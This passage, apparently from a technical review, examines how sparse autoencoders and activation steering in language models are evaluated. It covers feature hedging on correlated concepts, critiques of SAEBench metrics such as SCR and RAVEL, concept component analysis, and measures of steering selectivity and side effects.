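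A higher rate of toxicity among comments on a topic is a weaker reason to let the topic affect the toxicity score. If 28% of comments that mention homosexual people are toxic, compared with 8% of all comments, the topic helps predict toxicity. But in the sport example, the probe that uses the topic flags 38% of harmless sport texts and only 5% of other harmless texts. Dixon and colleagues point out that the effect of such a bias depends on how the classifier is used. If a website deletes flagged comments, the topic becomes harder to discuss there. If moderators review every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, harmless comments on the topic may appear sooner.

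Labels alone are not enough to determine which topics belong to the concept of toxicity. Ng and colleagues prove a second theorem for cases without a surrogate, showing that comparing several annotators recovers the factors they all use. If every annotator marks a topic as toxic for a bad reason, that topic is among the recovered factors, and their judgements provide no way to distinguish it from a legitimate part of toxicity.

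## Evaluating sparse autoencoders on correlated concepts

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trains without labels, so its training doesn't identify toxicity as a concept or specify which topics belong to it. If toxic texts tend to be about sport, training the SAE to reconstruct a language model's activations may itself favor a feature that mixes toxicity with sport. An evaluator needs to know when this happens and whether the standard benchmarks would detect it.

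### How an SAE blends two concepts

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied an SAE with a single feature, trained on artificial activations that contain two concepts. Each concept adds its own vector of length 1 when it is present, and the two vectors are perpendicular. Concept 1 is present in 25% of cases. The table shows how often concept 2 occurs with and without it, and what the feature learned:

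| Concept 2 when concept 1 is present | Concept 2 when concept 1 is absent | Correlation | What the feature learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0 | Concept 1 |
| 20% | 0% | 0.40 | Concept 1 plus some of concept 2 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.13 | Concept 1 plus some of concept 2, unless the sparsity penalty is high |
| 10% | 20% | −0.11 | Concept 1 minus some of concept 2 |

The reconstruction error explains the blending. In the second row, 20% of activations contain concept 1 alone, 5% contain both concepts, and the rest are empty. If the feature points at an angle θ from concept 1 towards concept 2, the average squared error is

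0.20 sin²θ + 0.05(1 − sin 2θ).

The first term is the error when concept 1 occurs alone, which grows as the feature tilts, and the second is the error when both concepts occur, which shrinks. For a small tilt θ, the increase in the first term is proportional to θ² and the decrease in the second is proportional to θ, so a small enough tilt always reduces the total error. The error is lowest at 13.3 degrees, where it is 0.038, compared with 0.05 at no tilt, and concept 2 has 24% of the weight of concept 1. In the SAE that Chanin and colleagues trained, concept 2 had about a quarter of the weight of concept 1.

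They call this feature hedging. A stronger sparsity penalty, which discourages active features, prevented it only in the third row. There, a feature that includes some of concept 2 also becomes active when concept 2 occurs alone, which increases the penalty. In the second row concept 2 never occurs alone, and in the fourth the feature subtracts concept 2, so blending doesn't make the feature active more often in either case.

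Hedging adds a positively correlated concept and subtracts a negatively correlated one. When the test data have the same correlation as the training data, MCC penalises these kinds of mixing least.

When the correlation is strong, an SAE can merge two factors completely into one feature. Suppose A and B, the two binary factors that agree nine times in ten, are represented by perpendicular vectors. A feature for A alone leaves an error of 0.25, even if the SAE's constant term supplies the average of B. A feature that responds equally to both leaves an error of only 0.05.

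### Too few features and too many

When Chanin and colleagues gave the SAE two features, it recovered both concepts perfectly in the positively and negatively correlated cases, even with a low sparsity penalty. They conclude that hedging comes from having too few features. The experiment supports this when correlations are weak and the SAE has exactly as many features as there are concepts.

Extra features can cause a different problem by letting an SAE learn combinations of factors. With three features, it could represent A and B as "both", "only A" and "only B". This reconstructs every case perfectly and uses an average of 0.55 active features per object, compared with 1.0 for separate A and B features. A penalty on the number of active features therefore favours the three combinations, although each depends on both factors. Chanin and colleagues mention a similar earlier warning that an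 SAE might invent a feature for red triangles in addition to features for red and for triangles.

Hierarchies cause another problem in wide SAEs, called feature absorption. A feature for US cities might stay off for New York, which has its own feature, because this leaves one fewer feature active. Absorption gets worse as an SAE gets wider and hedging gets worse as it gets narrower, so changing the width can replace one problem with the other.

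### Evidence from language models

Nobody knows the true concepts in a language model, so Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging indirectly. If a feature contains part of a concept that has no feature of its own, adding a feature for that concept should remove that part from the existing feature. They trained SAEs with between 128 and 65,536 features on activations from Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, added 64 features to each, and continued training with and without the new features. They measured how far the original features had moved along the directions of the new ones, and subtracted the movement along random directions.

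This measure was much higher in narrow SAEs, especially those with 4,096 features or fewer, and it did not reach zero in any SAE. In one example, a new feature for style sheets in web pages took a component out of an older feature for "rel", an HTML attribute that pages often use to link to style sheets.

The example fits the theory well, but the overall numbers are weaker evidence. Adding 64 features enlarges the smallest SAE by half and the largest by 0.1%. Because the measure averages over all the original features, it would fall with width even if each new feature disturbed the same number of old ones. Random directions may also be too weak a baseline. Language model activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so old and new features probably share the high-variance directions whether or not hedging occurs.

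### A benchmark with known concepts

Artificial data avoid this uncertainty. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates activations from 16,384 known concepts, many more than the activations have dimensions. To make concepts correlate, it draws correlated normal variables, one per concept, and counts a concept as present when its variable exceeds a threshold. It also arranges 10,880 of the concepts in hierarchies, where a specific concept can occur only with its more general parent.

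The recommended test uses SAEs with 4,096 features, fewer than the number of concepts, because this is probably also true of SAEs for real language models. The best SAE reached an average F1 of 0.88 when each feature was used to detect its closest concept. Supervised linear probes for the 4,096 most frequent concepts averaged 0.974, so the information was available, but the SAEs did not isolate it as well.

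When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso strengthened the correlations, the SAEs reconstructed the activations better but detected individual concepts slightly less well. Hedging would produce both effects, so a lower reconstruction error on correlated data is not evidence of cleaner features.

The benchmark reports a form of MCC that compares the directions of features and concepts instead of their activity, so correlation between concepts cannot inflate it in the way described earlier. But it is not very sensitive to slight blending, since the feature tilted by 13.3 degrees still scores 0.97.

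The artificial concepts are linear directions by construction, and nobody knows how strongly the concepts in a real model correlate. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore present the benchmark as a minimum requirement. An SAE that fails under these favourable conditions is unlikely to succeed on a language model, though passing does not guarantee success.

### Spurious correlation removal

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, assembled eight tests for SAEs trained on language models. One of them, spurious correlation removal (SCR), uses pairs of attributes such as profession and gender in short biographies, or product category and sentiment in reviews. It works as follows:

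1. Train a probe for profession on biased data, for example only male professors and female nurses. The probe can succeed by using profession, gender or both.
2. Find the k SAE features most strongly associated with gender.
3. Set those features to zero, without retraining the probe.
4. Measure the probe's accuracy on balanced data, where gender does not predict profession.

The score is the share of the lost accuracy that this recovers:

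SCR = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base).

A_base is the biased probe's accuracy on balanced data before features are removed, A_abl is its accuracy afterwards, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a probe trained on unbiased data. If these are 70%, 80% and 95%, the score is 0.4. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes removing gender features if the probe starts out worse at profession, and profession features if it starts out worse at gender.

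Several papers treat a high score as proof that an SAE has separated the concepts. *AdaptiveK* (2025) says its higher scores directly indicate better disentanglement, and *Aligned Training* (2026) takes a high score to mean that an SAE has isolated the unwanted attribute in dedicated features.

A small example shows that mixed features can score just as well. Let profession t and gender s each be −1 or 1. On the biased data they are always equal, so a typical probe gives every feature the same weight. On balanced data it is right whenever t and s agree and has to guess when they don't, for an accuracy of 75%. The table gives the SCR score after removing the one or two features most associated with gender:

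| Features | One removed | Two removed |
|---|---|---|
| t and s | 1 | −1 |
| t + 0.5s and 0.5t + s | 1 | −1 |
| t twice and s twice | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, removing 0.5t + s leaves t + 0.5s, which still has the same sign as t, so the probe is always right even though its remaining feature depends on gender. SCR can detect mixing only if the mixing is strong enough to change the probe's answer.

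The third row shows how SCR can reward an SAE for storing each concept several times. If the benchmark removes more features than gender occupies, it also removes other information, possibly including profession. SAEBench mostly reports results with 20 features removed. This may help explain why SCR ranked 11 of 35 trained SAEs above one built to return the true concepts in Chanin's test, described in the section on MCC and R².

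Matryoshka SAEs train nested subsets of their features so that each subset can reconstruct the activations on its own. This reduces absorption but makes the smallest subsets prone to hedging. In their hedging experiments, Chanin and colleagues varied the weight of these subsets during training. Most of the other SAEBench scores were best at an intermediate weight, but SCR tended to rise as the weight increased, which is also hard to reconcile with the usual interpretation of SCR. They could not fully explain why SCR disagreed with a closely related test.

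### Changing one attribute of an entity

*RAVEL* (2024) introduced a test of whether an interpretability method can change one attribute of an entity without changing the others. For example, the method should be able to make a language model treat Paris as a city in Japan while the model still completes "People in Paris speak" with "French". Country and language are strongly correlated across cities, so the test creates a rare combination.

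In the SAEBench version, the SAE encodes the activations for "Paris" and "Tokyo". Training determines which feature values to copy from Tokyo to Paris. The SAE then converts the altered features back into activations, and the model continues from there. The cause score measures how often the intended attribute changes, and the isolation score measures how often the other attributes stay the same. The disentanglement score is the average of the two.

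Correlation between attributes does not by itself limit the score, because the test intervenes on the model. Copying nothing gives a cause score of 0 and an isolation score near 1 if the SAE reconstructs activations accurately. Copying everything gives roughly the reverse. The two scores average about 0.5 in both cases, so 0.5 is a better reference point for the average than 0. An SAE that damages the activations can score well below 0.5.

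A high score shows that some set of features gives separate control over the attributes, but not that each attribute has a single feature, because the procedure may select many. Karvonen and colleagues also point out that changing a few important features can alter the model's behaviour even if the concept is spread over many others.

A low score may be due to the language model rather than the SAE. If the model's later layers derive the language from the country, changing only the country should change the language too. The SAE would then get a low isolation score even if it had separate features for country and language. Comparing the SAE with a supervised method on the same model helps distinguish the model's effect from the SAE's. In the original study, the best results on Llama2-7B came from a form of distributed alignment search, which learns the relevant directions from labelled examples.

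### The audit of May 2026

Chanin, who is also one of the authors of SAEBench, audited six of its scores in May 2026. Besides SCR and RAVEL, they were:

- **Sparse probing**, which trains a probe on only a few features and measures its accuracy. SAEBench has an original version with five datasets and a newer one with 113.
- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)**, which removes the features for one class, such as one profession, and checks whether only the probe for that class gets worse.
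- **Automated interpretability**, in which one language model describes a feature and another uses the description to predict when the feature is active.

For the audit, Chanin scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds, tracked the scores during training, and compared the scores of 35 SAEs on artificial data with how well they recovered the true concepts. The table gives the smallest difference between two SAEs that scoring each one once can reliably detect, and the scores' rank correlation with the direction-based MCC on artificial data.

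| Score | Smallest reliable difference | Correlation with true quality | During training | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (both versions) | 0.008 to 0.012 with 5 features | 0.49 to 0.87 with 16 features | Rises | Report |
| RAVEL, average | 0.004 | Could not be tested | Rises | Report |
| Automated interpretability | 0.016 | Could not be tested | Rises | Report |
| SCR | 0.031 with 10 features removed | 0.65 with 10 removed, −0.64 with 500 | Falls for some SAEs | Avoid |
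| TPP | 0.083 with 50 features removed | −0.03 with 10 removed | Falls if many features are removed | Avoid |

The SAE in the reseeding test had typical scores, with an SCR of 0.174 when 10 features were removed and a TPP of 0.094 when 50 were removed. The differences in the second column are about a sixth of that SCR score and nearly all of that TPP score, so two SAEs would have to differ by that much before a single run of each could separate them.

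Results also vary between training runs. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE from three random starting points each. With 10 features removed, the version with the best SCR score was different for each starting point. Only seven of the 34 scores and settings gave reliable evidence of a difference between the versions, and four of those seven measured basic properties such as reconstruction error.

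The strongest evidence against SCR is that its relationship with true quality reverses as more features are removed. Someone who removed 500 features would tend to prefer the worse SAEs. Removing 10 gives a correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.49 for sparse probing on single concepts with 16 features, so at that setting the artificial data do not show that SCR is worse than sparse probing, which the audit recommends.

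Two of the other arguments are less convincing. Chanin treats a score that falls as an SAE trains as clearly wrong, but separation could really get worse, because training lowers the reconstruction error and hedging is one way to do that. Chanin also reports that SCR's correlation with true quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across variants of the artificial data. But the three new variants had only five trained SAEs each. With five items and no real relationship, a rank correlation has a standard deviation of 0.5, so chance could account for much of the range.

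The artificial test also doesn't show how SCR scores an SAE that has blended two strongly correlated concepts, which is the hardest case. Its SCR tasks pair concepts from different hierarchies, and these are at most weakly correlated in the SAEs' training data. The concepts are strongly correlated only in the biased probe's training data.

In a further check of the recommended scores, Chanin shuffled an SAE's output directions, so that each feature was active on the same texts as before but changed the model's activations in the wrong way. The damaged SAE scored almost the same as the original on sparse probing and automated interpretability, but its SCR score fell from 0.208 to about 0 and its RAVEL score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. Sparse probing can therefore show that a few features detect a concept, but not that changing them would steer the model on that concept. Features can also score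 well on sparse probing even if they respond to a correlated concept.

Of the recommended scores, only RAVEL directly tests separate control, and its SAEBench version works only with Gemma-2-2b. The audit recommends the average of RAVEL's cause and isolation scores, but not either score alone. Across seeds, the two scores had standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018, while their average had a standard deviation of 0.001. If the scores varied independently, that figure would be about 0.013. The learned selection of features evidently trades one goal against the other, and the balance differs between runs. An evaluator who cares mainly about side effects needs to average the isolation score over several runs.

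*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (November 2026) still uses SCR and reports results for between 2 and 100 removed features. This range at least lets readers see whether a ranking depends on the number removed.

### Concept component analysis

*Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alternative to SAEs based on a theory of what language models represent. It treats each concept as a hidden variable with a fixed set of values, such as past or present for tense, and assumes that these variables generate the text. The concepts may depend on each other in any way.

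Their theorem concerns the activations f(x) from which a model predicts the next word after a text x. Under its conditions,

f(x) ≈ A · [log p(z₁ | x), …, log p(z_ℓ | x)] + b,

where p(zᵢ | x) lists the probabilities of each value of concept i given the text, A is a fixed matrix and b is a constant. The activations are thus approximately a linear mixture of terms that each concern one concept.

Dependence between concepts does not prevent this, because the theorem also assumes that the text almost completely determines every concept. For example, toxicity and sport may be correlated across a million comments. But if the text of a comment leaves almost no doubt about whether it is toxic and whether it is about sport, the probability of any combination of the two, given the text, is close to the product of their separate probabilities.

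Ambiguous texts, such as "They can't drive" without any context, violate this assumption because topic and toxicity remain dependent even after someone has read the text. The sentence could be a harmless remark about learner drivers or an insult about an ethnic group. If the two readings are equally likely, multiplying the separate probabilities of topic and toxicity gives a 25% chance of an insult about learner drivers, which matches neither reading.

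Liu and colleagues checked the assumption by training probes for 27 concepts and measuring how uncertain their predictions were. In models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, the uncertainty was mostly below 0.15 bits per concept. But the theorem requires the total uncertainty across all concepts to be close to zero. If a text involves 1,000 concepts with 0.1 bits of uncertainty each, the total could reach 100 bits.

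The method, ConCA, is designed to find a linear transformation that separates the mixture. A log-probability of zero means a concept value is certain, so ConCA applies its sparsity penalty to an approximation of the probabilities rather than to the features. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem guarantees only the linear mixture and that it is unclear whether sparsity is enough to recover each concept uniquely. The theory therefore does not rule out features that mix correlated concepts.

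They tested it in several ways:

- **Word pairs.** They trained a supervised probe for each of the 27 concepts on pairs that differ in one respect, such as male and female or singular and plural. They then matched each probe to one feature and averaged the correlations. The best version of ConCA scored about 0.70–0.80 on models from three families, compared with about 0.60–0.70 for SAEs.
- **Classification with few examples.** On 113 datasets, probes that used ConCA features often did better than those that used SAE features, but the differences were not statistically significant. On eight datasets that test a change in the data, such as altered names or translated text, ConCA did better in nearly every case.
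- **Dependent artificial concepts.** They generated five binary concepts from a random causal graph and trained a small model on the resulting data. The average correlation between probes and matching features was 0.81 for ConCA and 0.64 for an SAE.

The last test is the most relevant to correlated concepts. The graphs had an expected ten links, the most that five concepts can have, so the concepts influenced each other extensively. But Liu and colleagues drew the conditional probabilities at random between 0.2 and 0.8, which usually produces only weak correlations between pairs. The result is encouraging for weakly dependent concepts, but it does not show what happens when two concepts agree 90% of the time.

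Success is also measured with a matched correlation, like MCC, so blending correlated concepts can raise the score. A stronger test would change one artificial concept at a time and count how many features respond. Liu and colleagues did something similar with the word pairs and found that fewer ConCA features changed substantially. This is consistent with better separation, but features that respond weakly to everything would produce the same result.

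## Testing several concepts at once, by scoring and by steering

Counting how many features respond when one concept changes shows what the features detect, but not how changing one of those features affects the other concepts. Mueller and colleagues tested both on the same SAEs, using sentences in which they knew the values of four concepts and could control how strongly two of them were correlated.

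### Sentences with four known concepts

A grammar of templates and word lists produced 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences. Every sentence has a voice (active or passive), a tense (present or past), a sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and a domain (news, science, fantasy or other). These four concepts have 11 possible values in total. For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science.

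The concepts are independent by default. To correlate two values, usually positive sentiment and science, Mueller and colleagues raised the share of positive sentences among those about science. They kept the concepts uncorrelated in the test sentences.

They ran the sentences through two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and trained linear probes and four kinds of SAE on the activations. ReLU SAEs penalise the total activity of the features, while Top-K SAEs keep only the k most active ones. In SpADE, a feature's activity depends on how close the activations are to a learned point. The fourth kind, the sparse shift autoencoder, encodes the difference between two texts. For comparison, they scored SAEs that other researchers had trained on ordinary text.

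### What the scores found

Their version of MCC uses the training data to find the feature that correlates most strongly with each concept value, then measures that correlation on the test sentences. The concepts are uncorrelated in the test sentences, so correlation between them cannot inflate the score.

However, this version of MCC can match the same feature to several concepts. Suppose an SAE's only useful feature responds equally to two balanced, independent concepts. The feature correlates with each concept at 0.71, so the MCC is 0.71, while one-to-one matching would give about 0.35.

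Probes scored highest until the correlation setting reached 0.9, although their scores began to fall above 0.5. Among the methods that don't use labels, Top-K SAEs and sparse shift autoencoders did best, and the shift autoencoders' score held steady even at a setting of 1.0. Correlating past tense with passive voice instead gave broadly similar results. Mueller and colleagues conclude that, with the right architecture, a correlation may not matter until it is nearly complete.

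The steady score at 1.0 is puzzling, because they also note that no method can separate fully correlated concepts without further assumptions. The explanation lies in how they created the correlation. At a setting of 1.0 every science sentence is positive, but sentiment in the other domains stays evenly divided. If science still makes up a quarter of the sentences, the data look like this:

| | Positive | Neutral or negative |
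|---|---|---|
| Science | 25% | 0% |
| Other domains | 25% | 50% |

The correlation coefficient for this table is 0.58, and half of the positive sentences are not about science. A shift autoencoder trains on random pairs of sentences. Of these pairs, 12.5% differ in whether they are about science but not in whether they are positive, and 25% do the reverse. Each concept therefore changes without the other often enough to distinguish the two. The thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 may also be settings of this kind, in which case they would not apply to a dataset with a measured correlation of 0.5 or 0.9.

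All four kinds of SAE scored well on the DCI-ES measures of disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness, but poorly on completeness. A probe usually needed about ten features to predict a concept nearly as well as it could from the full activations, and with ReLU SAEs it was still improving at 50 features. So it seemed that most features concerned one concept, but that each concept was spread over several features.

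A high disentanglement score is weaker evidence here than it looks, because an SAE has far more features than there are concept values, and Joshi and colleagues found that extra codes raise this score even for mixed encoders. But extra codes can't fully explain the high score, because the models' original activations also have hundreds of dimensions and scored lower.

### Measuring spillover

Mueller and colleagues expected from these scores that steering might fail to change the target concept but would seldom change others. For each concept value, they took the feature most correlated with it and set that feature to five times its maximum in the training data. They then converted the features back into activations, added back the SAE's reconstruction error so that only the steering made a difference, and ran the model's remaining layers. They used a second set of linear probes at the final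 layer to measure the change in every concept value's log-odds.

The results form an effect matrix S, with a row for each steered feature and a column for each measured concept. This is an invented example:

| Feature steered | Past tense | Positive | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Positive | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Science | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

Selectivity compares a feature's effect on its own concept with its effects on the others. Independence compares the effect of a concept's own feature with the effects of the other features on that concept:

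selectivityᵢ = |Sᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ≠ᵢ |Sᵢⱼ|,

independenceᵢ = |Sᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ≠ᵢ |Sⱼᵢ|.

The past-tense feature has a selectivity of 2.0/0.4 = 5, the highest of the three. But past tense has the lowest independence, 2.0/2.0 = 1, because the other two features both change it. The science feature has a selectivity of only 0.4 and raises positive sentiment more than it raises science.

Two features are disjoint if the effect of steering them together equals the sum of their separate effects. The positive and science features are disjoint if steering both raises past tense by 2.0, positive sentiment by 4.5 and science by 1.5. Disjoint features can therefore still have a large effect on a concept that neither is meant to change. In this example, the two together raise past tense as much as the past-tense feature does.

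The denominators of the two ratios leave out the target's own effect, so the ratios have no upper limit. They also leave out other values of the same concept, such as news when the target is science. That leaves seven to nine other values, so a feature that moved everything equally would score between 0.11 and 0.14 rather than 0. A longer list of concepts lowers the ratio. If a feature moved each of 99 other concepts by 5% of its effect on the target, its selectivity would be only 0.2.

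### How much steering spilled over

The table gives the averages over concept values at two correlation settings:

| SAE | Setting | Selectivity, Pythia | Selectivity, Gemma | Independence, Pythia | Independence, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
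| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.72 |

A selectivity of 0.3 means that the unwanted effects add up to 3.3 times the intended one. There are seven to nine other values, so each unwanted effect averages 37–48% of the intended effect. Some features did much better than average, with selectivities of up to 1.29.

Stronger correlation in the SAE's training data did not consistently make this worse. When the correlation increased from 0.1 to 0.9, selectivity rose in four of the six comparisons and fell in two. But only one pair of values was correlated, and an average over 11 values could hide a change in that pair, just as average DCI scores hid mixed pairs in image models.

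A few samples of generated text suggest, but do not establish, that very strong correlation does matter. Gemma was given the opening "Once upon a time," with a science feature from an SAE turned up. When the SAE had been trained on uncorrelated data, Gemma wrote about a girl with a rare genetic disorder. When every science sentence in the SAE's training data had been positive, the girl had a heart condition and was also "brave".

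The low figures for ReLU SAEs may partly reflect how they were trained. Nearly half of their features were active at once, compared with at most 2.4% for Top-K SAEs, so they were hardly sparse. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) compared autoencoders that differed only in their penalty and found up to 4.9 times more drift in untargeted classes without the sparsity penalty. But sparsity isn't enough by itself, as the shift autoencoders on Pythia had only about 1% of their features active and still scored 0.29 at the lower setting.

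### Why effects can spill over and still add up

The separate effects of two features predicted their joint effect with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00 for every SAE, model and correlation setting in the comparison. This additivity is compatible with low selectivity if the path from the features to the final probes is roughly linear.

Turning feature i up by an amount a adds a·dᵢ to the activations, where dᵢ is the feature's output direction. If the path is linear, the log-odds of concept j change by a·(gⱼ·dᵢ), where gⱼ is the direction to which that probe is sensitive. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, uses the same approximation for small changes. Turning up a second feature k by b gives

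gⱼ·(a dᵢ + b dₖ) = a(gⱼ·dᵢ) + b(gⱼ·dₖ),

so the effects add up whatever the directions are. Selectivity requires something else, that gⱼ·dᵢ be close to zero for every concept except the target.

Some of the additivity comes from the experiment's design. Mueller and colleagues trained the shift autoencoders on the final layer, the same layer the probes read. A linear decoder followed directly by a linear probe guarantees additivity, so an R² of 1.00 there is not evidence about the language model. The result is informative for the other SAEs, which were at the middle layer, but even there a high R² doesn't rule out small departures from additivity. If every joint effect were 10% smaller than the sum of the individual effects, R² would still be about 0.99 when the effects average zero.

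There are no layers between the shift autoencoders' features and the probes, so the spillover must come from overlap between the features' output directions and the probes. Mueller and colleagues rightly conclude that the lack of interaction between two features does not show that they provide separate control.

### Features that detect and features that control

MCC and DCI evaluate when a feature is active, which depends on the SAE's encoder, while steering depends on the direction that the decoder adds to the activations. A feature could therefore be active only for science sentences and still push the activations towards positive sentiment when someone turns it up, possibly because of feature hedging.

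Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured separately how well a feature detects a concept and how well it controls the model's output. They list the 20 words or word fragments that the feature's output direction most promotes. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating text fragments that are on this list. The output score measures how much turning up the feature raises the probability of a listed fragment after a neutral prompt.

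Few of the 100 features sampled from each layer of two Gemma 2 models had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of the layers mostly detected concepts in the input, while those in the last third mostly controlled the output. One feature that responded to the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Turning it up far enough made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". Turning up another feature, with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, produced fluent text about hair.

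Arad and colleagues report that discarding features with low output scores improves steering two- to threefold on a standard benchmark. This figure comes from comparing their filtered scores of 0.55 and 0.47, at two layers, with earlier published scores of 0.19 and 0.14. Their own run without filtering scored 0.29 and 0.39, so filtering alone improved the scores by factors of only 1.9 and 1.2. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds that choosing the features most correlated with a behaviour is not the best way to steer it.

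Mueller and colleagues chose features for the effect matrix by correlation, mostly at the middle layer, where Arad and colleagues found that both scores tend to be low. A feature that detects a concept without controlling it would have a small effect on its target and therefore low selectivity. The low completeness could also reduce selectivity, since steering one of ten features may change only part of the concept.

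To test this, Mueller and colleagues repeated the experiment with features chosen for their estimated influence on a final-layer probe for the target. The effects were much larger, but selectivity and independence were generally slightly lower. Choosing features that detect a concept rather than control it therefore does not explain the spillover. More selective features might still exist, because this method selects for a large effect on the target and ignores side effects. An evaluator could choose features by their selectivity on half of the sentences and report their selectivity on the other half.

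### Whether the probes or the strength could be responsible

Mueller and colleagues checked that each final-layer probe predicted its own concept accurately and unrelated concepts only at chance. They take this as evidence that the probes did not cause the spillover, but a probe can pass this check and still respond to the wrong concept.

Suppose A and B are independent, balanced concepts with values of −1 and 1, and a probe for B computes B + 0.6A. The output always has the same sign as B, so its sign predicts B perfectly and A at chance level. But steering A from −1 to 5 raises the output by 3.6, while changing B from −1 to 1 raises it by only 2. A better check would compare the probe's output on unsteered sentences that differ in only one concept. The grammar can easily generate such sentences.

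A probe can also miss a side effect. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) gradually made a concept more dependent on the properties that steering was supposed to preserve. The steering got a perfect classifier score throughout, but its error relative to the correct result rose from 0.011 to 0.206.

A change in a probe's output also does not always mean a change in behaviour. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), steering changed an internal readout on every dataset but hardly changed judged behaviour on most of them. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, one setting made the readout negative while judged sycophancy reached its maximum.

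The strength of steering is a less likely explanation for low selectivity. Selectivity is a ratio of effects, so if the effects grow in proportion to the strength, a gentler setting would give the same score. But the reported selectivities were all measured at five times the training maximum, which is extreme. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, recommends measuring the target, the behaviours that should stay the same and any general loss of ability over a range of strengths.

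### Side effects in generated text

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, avoided both problems by scoring what the models wrote. They steered three language models towards behaviours such as concision, thoroughness and refusal, at strengths where the text did not obviously break down. Another model then rated every response from 1 to 4 on each of 67 behaviours.

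Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, with a median size of 0.20–0.25 points. Steering along random directions changed the ratings by only about 0.007. Spillover therefore occurs even without a linear probe or extreme steering. Ong and colleagues steered along the difference between average activations for contrasting prompts, so their figures do not measure how selective SAE features are. Many of the behaviours they tested also overlap in meaning, and a single pattern, roughly elaborate versus terse, explained about 64% of the variation in their effect matrix.

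The effects were often asymmetric. When two behaviours affected each other, the effects had opposite signs in 18–26% of cases. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. No measure of similarity between two directions can predict this asymmetry, because its value is the same whichever direction is steered. The best such measure explained at most 23% of the variation. An evaluator therefore has to steer each concept in turn to find its side effects, rather than infer them from the angle between two features.

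Some spillover follows from what the concepts mean. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) steered a model as it read short stories and asked it to rate their emotions. Steering towards sadness also raised its ratings of anger and lowered those of happiness. Distances between emotions in a map of the model's unsteered ratings had a correlation of 0.65 with these side effects. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that the link between sentiment and toxicity may also be inherent, because toxic text is usually negative. This explanation is weaker for the generated sentences, in which tense and domain have no such connection.

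An average effect can also hide differences between texts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed single features from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and recorded how its next-word predictions changed. Of 10,632 features with enough data that were associated with cities and their countries, only 25 shifted the predictions in a consistent direction. This test is strict because it covers the whole vocabulary, so a feature might reliably affect one concept and still fail because its effects on other words vary.

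Duan measured consistency as the average absolute cosine between a feature's effect in one context and its mean effect, where 1 means all the effects lie along one line. Among the features in the final comparison, consistency was above 0.8 for Pythia-70M but only about 0.2 for Gemma-2-2B, the two models Mueller and colleagues used. A matrix of average effects may therefore describe individual sentences much better for Pythia than for Gemma. A zero in the matrix could mean that steering never moves a concept, or that it raises the concept in half the sentences and lowers it in the rest. Averaging the absolute changes across sentences would distinguish the two cases.
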